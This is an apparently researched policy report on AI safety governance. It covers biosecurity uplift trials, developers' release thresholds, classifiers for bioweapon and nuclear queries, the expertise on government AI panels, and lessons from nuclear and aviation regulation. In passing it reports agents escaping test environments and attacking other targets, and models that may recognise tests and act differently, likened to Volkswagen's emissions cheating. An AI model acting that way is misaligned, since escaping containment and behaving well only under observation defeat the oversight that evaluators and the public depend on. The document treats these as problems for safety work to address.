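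Test scores and laboratory results differ partly because of who asks the questions. Experts write VCT questions in the right technical terms and include the facts that matter, while a beginner may not know which facts matter or notice when an answer is wrong. When participants had to choose materials for assembling DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner than those without it but were no more likely to order the right materials.

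Laboratory work also takes skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any AI model. The models could process photographs of an experiment, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so access alone was evidently not enough.

A long procedure can easily fail even if each step usually works. A person who gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time will complete all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Participants could try again as often as they liked, but eight weeks was not long enough for most of them to succeed.

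The trial could have overstated the danger, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which a real attacker would find difficult. It could also have understated the danger, because the models are now more than a year old, and later ones can work for hours as agents with specialised biology software. More than half of the people without AI also learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. If practical skill is less of a barrier than biologists assumed, the knowledge that AI can supply matters more.

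A quicker method is to have trained staff try out the instructions a model writes. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes SecureBio's work checking AI-generated protocols in real laboratories. This can establish whether the protocols work for trained staff, but not whether a beginner could follow them.

### Decisions about release

Developers added safeguards without waiting for laboratory trials. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, according to Anthropic's *System card*. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders marked them. The average mark was 25% for people with only the internet and 63% for people who also had Opus 4. In July, OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT agent as if it could help a novice do severe harm, though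 the company had no definitive evidence that it could. Both companies added filters that check conversations for dangerous biology and tightened security against theft of their models.

The trial in Cambridge doesn't show that the companies were wrong. It could not rule out a doubling of a novice's chance of success, and they had to decide before anyone had run it. If they made a mistake, it inconvenienced some biologists, but a mistake in the other direction might have been much worse.

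By 2026 the question about known weapons was all but settled for the developers' leading models, and Anthropic turned its attention to CB-2. It has become less sure that its models fall below that threshold. In June, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 fell below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, issued later that month, also placed that model below CB-2, because it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

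Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company also changed the threshold itself in August. Developers can have good reasons to revise a definition as models improve, but if a developer changed a threshold to suit a release date, outsiders would struggle to prove it.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was Anthropic's most difficult case so far, but the company again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's long review, quotes much of the evidence. Specialists spent up to 16 hours on one of two problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Sixteen people worked on each problem, and 13 of the bacteriophage group and 14 of the rare-earth group said that they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work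 without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the graders were right, the model made these specialists roughly seven times faster, since 16 hours is two working days.

However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that had little to do with the problem. Anthropic described these errors as "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". An expert would have to catch them, so the model could not yet replace an expert.

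Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. Anthropic could easily address the first complaint by announcing before the next trial what result would count as crossing the threshold, such as a feasibility score of 6. It could also set warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, each with its own safeguards, so that less would depend on a single judgement.

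### Blocking dangerous requests without blocking biologists

Once a model reaches CB-1, its developer needs filters that recognise dangerous requests, and specialists help decide what to block. SecureBio has written 542 sample prompts for this purpose, sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer.

The sorting is difficult because legitimate and dangerous work can look the same. When Anthropic revised its filters in 2026, it gave the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A capable attacker can disguise a project as ordinary research, and a filter strict enough to stop the attacker will also stop many scientists. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, but kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology (Constantin,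 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Anthropic also checks users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology filters. Biomedical researchers who want fewer restrictions can apply for Mythos, and the company vets their organisations first. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. DNA suppliers likewise screen both the order and the customer.

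These measures are mostly voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. In *Anthropic report*, a commentary by a physician, Gounder (2026) objects that blocking this work was the company's choice and that no law would have stopped it from allowing the work.

### The nuclear classifier

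Nonprofits can write good biology tests because most of the relevant knowledge is in journals and most of the experts work at universities. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret until the government releases it, no matter who produced it. An AI company can't lawfully compile a list of the facts its model should withhold. It also can't easily find out whether a model's answer is correct, because a truthful reply from someone who knows could disclose a secret.

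The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, has staff who can judge whether an AI model reveals sensitive nuclear information. They began testing Anthropic's models in a secure environment in April 2024. That October, President Biden called on the department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported.

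In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and the department's laboratories to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. They built it in four steps:

1. NNSA staff drew on their testing to write a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a level of classification that they could share with the company.
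2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. The company generated several hundred artificial conversations, because it did not want to hand over its users' real ones.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled these correctly, and Anthropic adjusted it and repeated the test.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, but the test was small. It used just over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the published percentages imply that only about 80 of them were harmless. By the formula the reactor analysts used, no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts rules out only false-alarm rates above about 4%.

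When real threats are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most flags wrong. Suppose that one in 1,000 conversations about nuclear subjects is concerning, and that the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 95 concerning ones and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Anthropic saw something similar when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which analyses several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as being about current events. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running.

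Scientists outside the government can't check the NNSA's list, so this arrangement is harder to scrutinise than a biology test. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing the list of warning signs would help people get around it. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the industry's Frontier Model Forum. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum publishes material on this subject only after specialists have reviewed it.

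### Funding, access and worn-out tests

Critics suspect that biology gets so much attention because a wealthy funder was worried about it, and the funding clearly had some effect. Anthropic reported testing Mythos Preview on biology through expert questioning, two trials with people and several automated tests, while for chemical weapons it relied on questioning by two experts. Other dangers might look just as serious if somebody had spent as much on measuring them.

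But specialists have good reasons to start with biology. A pathogen that spreads can kill far more people than a chemical can, and American intelligence agencies warned in their 2026 threat assessment that synthetic biology could lead to new biological threats. The funders have also paid for research that did not support their concerns. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped pay for the trial with novices, and each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, yet the researchers reported that AI made no significant difference to the main result.

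A related worry is that developers decide what outsiders may test. SecureBio had a week to test GPT-5.5. OpenAI had switched off its filters, but the model itself still refused some requests, so SecureBio could not draw firm conclusions about some tasks. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 for its ability to do AI research, under an unpaid agreement that allowed Anthropic to review and edit the summary. Biology testers who work under similar agreements have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. They can reply that a week with an unreleased model is much better than no access, and that SecureBio did publish unflattering findings, including that the model's refusals were unreliable.

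The tests are also becoming less informative. Once a model has outscored every expert on the VCT, a higher score is weak evidence that it has become more dangerous. Scores can still rise, because the leading models get more than 40% of the questions wrong, but there is no higher human score to compare them with. SecureBio has responded with harder tests in which models use biological software to complete a task, and its dashboard should show when a test has stopped being informative. Even so, the evidence that counts for CB-2 now comes mainly from exercises with specialists, which cost more than automated tests and which few people are qualified to take part in.

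Several proposals in 2026 would give evaluators a right of access, as Illinois will give auditors from 2028. A biologist would also need a version of the model without filters or trained refusals, and more than a week to question it. The developer should not be able to edit the findings. Some of them would be too dangerous to publish in full, however, so somebody else would have to decide what to leave out. In the trial with novices, the advisory board made that decision. Its members were experts in virology, biosecurity and national security, including the two funders' representatives.

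## Who takes part in AI policy now

Biosecurity specialists write many of the tests that AI developers rely on. Governments also have committees of outside advisers on AI. These committees would benefit from people who have inspected a reactor or investigated an air crash, but so far they have very few.

### Seven seats in 195

The table counts anyone whose main work, for at least part of a career, was nuclear technology or nuclear arms control, aviation or spaceflight, or biosecurity. Executives count as well as engineers. Side projects don't qualify, so the table excludes Vincent Lenders, a member of the EU's panel who helped found a research network that tracks aircraft but whose main field is computer security.

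Most official lists give only a member's name and current employer or nationality, so the counts are minimums. A zero means nobody with such a career is identifiable.

| Body | People | Nuclear | Aerospace | Biosecurity | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026, writers and advisers | 60 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Most earlier careers |
| The same report's government nominees, July 2025 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Most earlier careers |
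| EU AI Act scientific panel, 2026 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Most earlier careers |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2026 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Jobs left out of short biographies |
| UK AI Security Institute, senior leaders, 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Changes since 2025 |
| CAISI, permanent director | Vacant | – | – | – | Careers of acting managers |
| US Homeland Security AI board, 2024 | 22 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Little |

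Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the latest edition. Its 60 writers and advisers include one aerospace specialist, John McDermid, who has worked on the safety of aircraft software. Richard Moulange and Nicole Wheeler, also among the 60, work on biosecurity.

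Governments and international organisations also nominate people to review drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain's nominee on the July 2025 list was Chris Johnson, a computer scientist who has studied accident investigation and air traffic safety. The United Nations nominated Amandeep Gill, a former Indian diplomat who had worked on nuclear disarmament. The membership has changed since then, and the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the countries with a nominee.

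The EU's panel advises the officials who enforce the AI Act. The European Commission lists 60 members, including Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, two physicians who specialise in biosecurity. The UN's panel writes an annual scientific assessment. The United Nations' *Panel Members* has a short biography of each of the 40 members, and none includes a career in nuclear power, aviation safety or biosecurity. The member with the closest background is Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a Turkish physicist who studies radiation in space.

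The British institute's interim director in 2025, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Three of its other senior leaders that year, Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung and Christopher Summerfield, had worked for AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, was a lawyer. The leaders' backgrounds don't show those of the staff below them, and both institutes need biologists to test models for biological risks.

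Job titles can be a poor guide to safety expertise, as with some members of the Homeland Security board. Its two aerospace members were Ed Bastian, chief executive of Delta Air Lines, and Kathy Warden, chief executive of Northrop Grumman. Another member ran Occidental, which had operated the Piper Alpha oil platform. All three led companies with large safety departments, but none had made a career as a safety engineer. The Trump administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

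Without that board, the table lists seven specialists in 195 seats, or about 4%. Four work on biosecurity, two work on the safety of aircraft and similar systems, and one was a nuclear diplomat. No one in the table is known to have designed, run or inspected a reactor. Some of the machine learning researchers may have started out in one of these industries, but even three times as many specialists would fill only about one seat in nine.

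A committee can learn about safety methods without including the people who invented them. The EU's panel includes Anna Katariina Wisakanto, who led the work on adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI, and Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. They can explain to officials how fault trees and inquiries are useful. Someone who had used fault trees for 20 years could also explain which parts usually turn out to be wrong.

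### How the committees choose

The low count partly reflects what the organisers asked for. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered its open call, and the selectors looked for outstanding expertise in "AI and related fields". They also considered geography, gender and the balance between developing and developed countries. A retired crash investigator could have applied, but would have been competing with some of the world's best-known computer scientists on AI expertise.

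The EU's criteria were more open to experts from other fields. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, in areas that included risk assessment methods, which nuclear engineers have practised since the 1970s. The Commission accepted at most three nationals of any country. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes the selected members as having experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society.

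On 9 October 2026 the EU panel held a special meeting to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. Machine learning researchers are the right people to discuss monitoring and self-improvement, but a panel of 60 could easily have included a few professional accident investigators to discuss the incidents.

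Some of the same people also serve on several bodies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Three other contributors to the report also sit on the EU panel. Five of the EU panel's 60 members are current or former members of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge. Some overlap is natural in a young field, but people who have worked together may share assumptions about which risks matter.

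In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), the distant future and human extinction had formed one community, which trained its own newcomers and produced much of the research that its members cited. Members then took the community's ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations.

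The paper explains how a field can grow quickly without hiring many outsiders, but it doesn't show that the field's conclusions are wrong. Reactor engineers in the 1950s were also a small group who knew one another. They were right about a lot, but they tended to miss the same things.

In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from major AI conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. This suggests that an engineer who attends none of these conferences is even less likely to be invited to collaborate. Balint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh were more hopeful in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They found that much published AI safety research already dealt with practical problems familiar from other technologies, and argued that the field should present itself more broadly. Kasirzadeh also helped write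 the International AI Safety Report.

### Other ways in

Aerospace engineers have done most of their work on AI policy through technical standards. Since 2019, an SAE International committee and its European counterpart have been writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, much as an earlier generation wrote DO-178 for ordinary software. Their expertise is very relevant to this work, but the work mainly concerns narrow systems that stay fixed after training. It does not cover a frontier model that runs thousands of agents on the internet.

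Public consultations are open to everyone, so a reactor engineer could comment on NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally, and the International AI Safety Report had dozens of informal reviewers, including Seth Donoughe and Jasper Götting of SecureBio and the systems engineer Roel Dobbe. Reviewers can point out mistakes, but they usually join after others have chosen the questions.

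Fellowships bring specialists into government for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists and engineers in Washington since 1973. The newer Horizon Fellowship places people who know about AI or biosecurity. It receives funding from Coefficient Giving, which is also the main funder of the biosecurity groups that test models. Research institutes such as RAND and Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience employ specialists in both AI and biosecurity and advise officials.

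Companies pay better and can offer access to unreleased models, but a specialist who takes a job at one may become ineligible for public roles. The EU's rules, published on EUR-Lex, require members of the scientific panel to be independent of every AI provider and to declare their interests. The EU thus gains independence but loses some inside knowledge. Aviation regulators made the opposite choice when they let Boeing's engineers certify Boeing's designs.

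Heidy Khlaaf led safety audits of systems that included nuclear power plants before she moved into AI. In 2022 she and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for analysing the hazards of models that write code. As in safety engineering, the method started from the harm a system could do and worked back to what the developer should measure. She later criticised, from outside the developers, how AI companies use the word "safety".

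McDermid came to AI policy through academia. He helped make the University of York a centre for research on safety-critical software, and researchers there now write about safety cases for AI. He also reviewed drafts of the International AI Safety Report as a senior adviser. The writers used reviewers' suggestions where they thought it appropriate, so nobody outside the project can tell what his comments changed.

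Gill represented India at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018. He now coordinates the secretariat of the UN's scientific panel. His experience in getting rival governments to agree on a text and keep meeting helped create an institution, but by design the secretariat has no say in the panel's scientific findings.

### Who writes about the nuclear comparison

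In AI policy, far more people write about the lessons of nuclear history than have worked in the nuclear industry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that examine a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI. Sophia Hatz found them by searching academic databases and the web. She works at Uppsala University, in its peace research department and its centre for nuclear disarmament.

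She sorted the works into four groups:

- the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control;
- security and strategy, including arms races and deterrence;
- international institutions and treaties;
- safety regulation within a country.

The last group is the only one mainly about preventing accidents. In discussing it, Hatz cites seven works, all from 2024 or 2025, on subjects such as risk management, audits, liability and incident reporting. In most of the literature, then, "nuclear" refers to bombs and treaties rather than to how regulators decide that a reactor is safe.

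Hatz does not record the authors' careers, but her reference list suggests backgrounds in AI governance and security studies. Three of the historical and strategic studies came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and others from RAND and similar institutes. The authors closest to nuclear subjects are mostly scholars, such as Edward Geist of RAND, who has written a history of civil defence against nuclear attack. None of the prominent authors appears to have operated or inspected a reactor.

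Working experience in these fields matters more for some purposes than for others. Toby Ord, a philosopher, did not need to know how to run a reactor to use the Manhattan Project's failure to keep its secrets from Soviet spies as an argument against leaving AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Someone proposing to copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would benefit more from having worked there, because the published rules don't show which requirements inspectors rely on and which only create paperwork.

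Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. She argues that it gives researchers a vocabulary for strategy, helps them learn from failed policies, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss because governments once considered equally bold ones. Her example is the many criticisms of an "IAEA for AI". Scholars who compared AI with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, learned that software would be much harder to inspect. This is a fair defence of reading history, but it sets a low standard, since a comparison can meet it without producing a policy that works.

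### The offer from arms control

Some nuclear specialists want a larger role in AI policy. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (2025), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a defence and security think tank, Andrew Jones argues that nuclear policy experts must help govern AI. The views are his own, as the network takes no formal positions.

His argument is that AI presents problems these experts already know. It has peaceful and destructive uses, and it could shorten the time that leaders have to decide in a crisis and push rival states into an arms race. Specialists in arms control have spent decades building agreements between governments that distrust each other. Jones suggests that they:

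- help companies improve the parts of their safety frameworks that deal with nuclear and other weapons;
- invite AI company staff to policy workshops and unofficial diplomatic meetings;
- apply what they know about export controls, for example from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate their rules for selling nuclear technology.

Jones accepts the usual objections that governments do not control AI development as they controlled the bomb, that nobody has reliable tools for verifying an agreement, and that software is harder to contain than uranium. But he argues that a new kind of challenge is a reason for nuclear experts to lead rather than stay away. His argument supports including them more than it supports putting them in charge, because verification is the part of arms control that AI negotiators most need, and he concedes that reliable tools for it do not yet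 exist.

The commentary also gives no example of a nuclear specialist who had contributed to AI safety, although NNSA staff had by then been testing Anthropic's models for about a year. They could do this because, unlike most diplomats, they knew about weapons design. Jones's workshops would bring in a different group of nuclear experts, and neither group would know much about running a complicated plant safely.

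### David Robinson's resignation

The request for that third kind of expert came from David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), though some headlines called him an engineer. Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026) reported that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework.

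Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this was no longer acceptable because the failures were becoming more dangerous. Edward Teller had said much the same about reactors in the 1940s. Robinson pointed to the summer's incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments and attacked other targets. He thought such mistakes were typical of a company that worked with so much "speed and flexibility", according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

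A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI companies to work more like airlines and nuclear plants, with slow, careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

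Robinson knew OpenAI's procedures well, so he is well placed to say what the company lacked, but he has less direct knowledge of what nuclear engineers could supply. His proposal is strongest for the test environments. Keeping 1,200 agents isolated from the internet and from one another is an engineering problem that people who check whether backup systems share a cable would recognise. Robinson also worries that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and may then behave differently, a problem reactor engineers have not faced with their equipment.

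OpenAI's reply mentions outside testers but not people from other industries. It could have hired a few without waiting for a law.

### Who the American proposals would bring in

The main American proposals of 2026 would bring in more weapons and security specialists than safety engineers. President Trump's June order on hacking tests relies on the National Security Agency, so it mainly calls for cybersecurity specialists.

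OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, published the same month, gives more detail on staffing. It would let CAISI hire quickly and offer competitive pay, under rules like those the government used for its semiconductor programme. Experienced "AI researchers, engineers, and safety experts" could join temporarily. Other agencies would have to lend CAISI people and data on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and CAISI would get access to classified computers.

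These ideas are practical, because CAISI can't afford its own experts on every weapon and the Energy Department already has some of the best. Classified computers would also let those experts test a model on questions they can't write down elsewhere. Weapons specialists on loan would help CAISI judge what a model could do in the wrong hands, but not whether a developer's monitoring would fail along with its other safeguards, or whether the developer's managers listen to bad news. The blueprint's "safety experts" could include people from aviation or nuclear power, though in a document about AI the phrase more likely means AI safety researchers.

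The blueprint would also let CAISI give grants to universities and young organisations that assess AI models. This might be the easiest way for experts from the older industries to take part, since a university with a nuclear engineering department could apply with a team of nuclear engineers and AI researchers. The FRONTIER Act in the House would create more demand for auditors, and some could come from firms that already inspect aircraft or power plants. Senator Markey's bill for a review board comes closest to specifying these professions, because the board would employ its own engineers and forensic experts.

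## Whether the experience carries over to AI

Very few people who have inspected reactors or investigated air crashes sit on the committees that advise governments about AI. This is a loss only if their experience is still useful when the hazard is a language model.

### The case for transfer

Much of what these experts know is about people and companies. A member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) learns to question designers who understand the reactor better than she does. A British nuclear inspector knows how to make a company prove that its plant is safe. An NTSB investigator can get the facts from a manufacturer without letting the manufacturer interpret them. These skills don't depend on the physics of reactors or wings, and anyone who oversees an AI developer needs them too.

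Safety methods have also moved between industries before. Britain extended safety cases from nuclear reactors to oil platforms. After losing the space shuttle Challenger, NASA turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers had developed.

Surgery is a harder test, because patients vary far more than aircraft do. In 2008 the World Health Organization published a 19-item checklist for operating theatres, written by the surgeon Atul Gawande and his colleagues with advice from a Boeing specialist in pilots' checklists. At eight hospitals around the world, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when teams began using it. Ontario later required its hospitals to report whether they used the checklist. At 101 of them, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% after they adopted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

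The first study may have overestimated the benefit, since it only compared each hospital's results before and after adopting the checklist. But its hospitals also had help teaching their teams to use the checklist, while some in Ontario may only have ticked the boxes. If that explains the different results, copying another industry's checklist is not enough, and AI companies would do better to hire people who have used these methods than to read about them.

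### How AI differs

According to Hatz, people who reject the nuclear comparison usually say that AI has too many uses, changes too fast and is too hard to detect. Each of these differences makes some of the older methods unusable, but not others.

| How AI differs | What this weakens | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| No settled theory of how models fail | Calculated accident rates, pass marks | Investigations, near-miss reports, independent barriers |
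| One model has thousands of uses | Approval for a single stated use | Controls on a short list of catastrophes |
| New models arrive every few months | Design reviews that take years | Inspection of the company |
| Copying a model is cheap | Recalls after release | Review before release, protection against theft |
| Models may recognise a test | Good behaviour in tests as proof of safety | Isolation, checks during ordinary use |

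The most serious difference is that AI lacks a theory. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, self-improvement or even a model's ability to help with weapons. Without them, a certifier has no standard to check a model against.

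Investigators can start work before anyone can reliably predict how a technology will fail. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in mid-air in early 1954. The Comet's designers knew about metal fatigue but had badly misjudged how soon it would crack the cabin. British investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside until it burst, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Designers of later airliners used the findings. AI investigators have an advantage because, with the developer's permission, they can run an exact copy of a model thousands of times in the same situation.

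The general-purpose use of AI models causes problems mainly for approvals. The FAA certifies an airliner to carry passengers between airports, whereas the same AI model can be used for many unrelated tasks, including giving medical advice. An AI regulator can avoid part of this problem by working back from the worst outcomes, since there are far fewer ways a model might help kill thousands of people than there are uses for it. This approach leaves out ordinary harms such as a wrong diagnosis, which the hospital is better placed to prevent.

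New AI models come out too quickly for a full review of each one to be practical. Anthropic assessed new versions of its Mythos model in June, September and November 2026. At that rate, about seven newer versions would appear during an 18-month review, the limit President Trump set for new reactors. But the FAA also certifies factories, and INPO evaluates how a utility runs its plant. Findings from a similar inspection of an AI developer should stay valid longer than a model's test score. Such an inspection can still miss a dangerous product from a respected company, such as the 737 MAX, so someone would also have to review the largest changes in each model.

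The ease of copying AI models matters most after a mistake. In March 2019 regulators could ground the whole Boeing 737 MAX fleet because airlines knew where each aircraft was. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it even faster. Once thieves have copied the model, or the developer has published it for anyone to download, nobody can get all the copies back. Biologists have more experience with this problem than nuclear engineers do, because nobody can recall a published genetic sequence either. They warned about mirror-image bacteria before anyone had made them.

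David Robinson fears that AI models may behave well only during tests. Engineers have already dealt with a product that did this. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and to turn their pollution controls down at other times. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

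Monitoring a model's ordinary work is equivalent to the road test. It is less conclusive, because the car's software looked for a few fixed signs of a test, while a capable model might detect a check from almost any clue. So developers also need barriers that work however the model behaves, such as a test computer with no physical connection to the internet.

### An agency like the NRC

In a Substack post on 10 September 2026, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, called for "a federal agency like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". By the end of the month he was planning a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relays its main points from CNBC. The agency would license the training and use of frontier models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency, much as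 the NRC keeps inspectors at reactors. The bill would also ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and the agency approves.

When Khanna suggested an independent agency like the NRC in June, Blake Scholl, who founded the supersonic aircraft company Boom, objected. Many people in technology see the NRC as a warning, because the American nuclear industry almost stopped building reactors. A rule also held back technology in Scholl's own industry. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so a company gained nothing by designing a quieter aircraft. It lasted until President Trump ordered the FAA to lift it in 2025.

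### Why American reactors became expensive

The case against the NRC rests largely on construction costs. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke (2026) argues that the rise in American costs was a policy choice, since some other countries avoided a similar rise. South Korea's cost per kilowatt fell about 40% between its first reactor and its most recent one. China's fell from about $5,180 at Daya Bay, which it began building in 1987 with French technology, to about $1,300 for its latest design.

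Pielke puts most of the blame on the NRC's power to order design changes at plants already under construction. He cites research by Jessica Lovering and colleagues showing that reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and later finished had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. He attributes the difference to physical rework, not to interest on loans. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* similarly argues that America's failure to settle on standard designs can't explain such an increase.

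*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and his MIT colleagues, examined 50 years of American construction data. It found that later plants of an existing design had cost more than the first one, when experience should have made them cheaper. Soft costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of a containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Safety regulation was one of numerous causes, according to MIT News.

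The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose the NRC orders a company to move a pipe after workers have poured the wall that holds it. The company keeps paying the crew and its supervisors while the crew waits three weeks for new drawings. The company records this as a labour cost, though the NRC's order caused it. On a badly organised site, the same crew might have lost those three weeks waiting for parts. Any percentage that researchers attribute to regulation therefore depends on how they classify such delays.

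The industry also had problems other than cost. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and after 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities ordered no reactors for about 30 years. The Regulatory Review's *Why U.S. Nuclear Licensing Moves So Slowly* (2026) lists cheap gas, expensive finance and the politics of nuclear waste alongside licensing. Even Ho Nieh, the NRC chairman who is rewriting the agency's rules, blames the failure of the next revival on "three F's": fracking, the financial crisis and Fukushima, according to the Washington Examiner's *The man leading Trump's nuclear renaissance*.

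Low costs abroad don't prove that less oversight would be safe, either. In 2012 South Korea found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, and it had to shut two reactors. The forgery probably explains little of Korea's cost advantage, but it suggests that suppliers needed more careful checking.

The most useful finding for AI is that rules that change halfway through a project cost far more than strict rules that a company knows about from the start. An AI regulator could settle its requirements before a developer begins an expensive training run, and keep a separate power to intervene if an accident reveals something new. Without that power, it could not act on what investigators learned. Late changes should do less damage in AI than they did in nuclear construction, because most changes to a model's safeguards cost much less than rebuilding a concrete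 wall.

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) outlines an agency along these lines. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, would have the agency weigh costs and benefits when it writes ordinary rules, and would give it explicit authority to issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should license models. Licensing would be the power most like the NRC's and the most likely to slow developers down.

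### Experts, industry and the public

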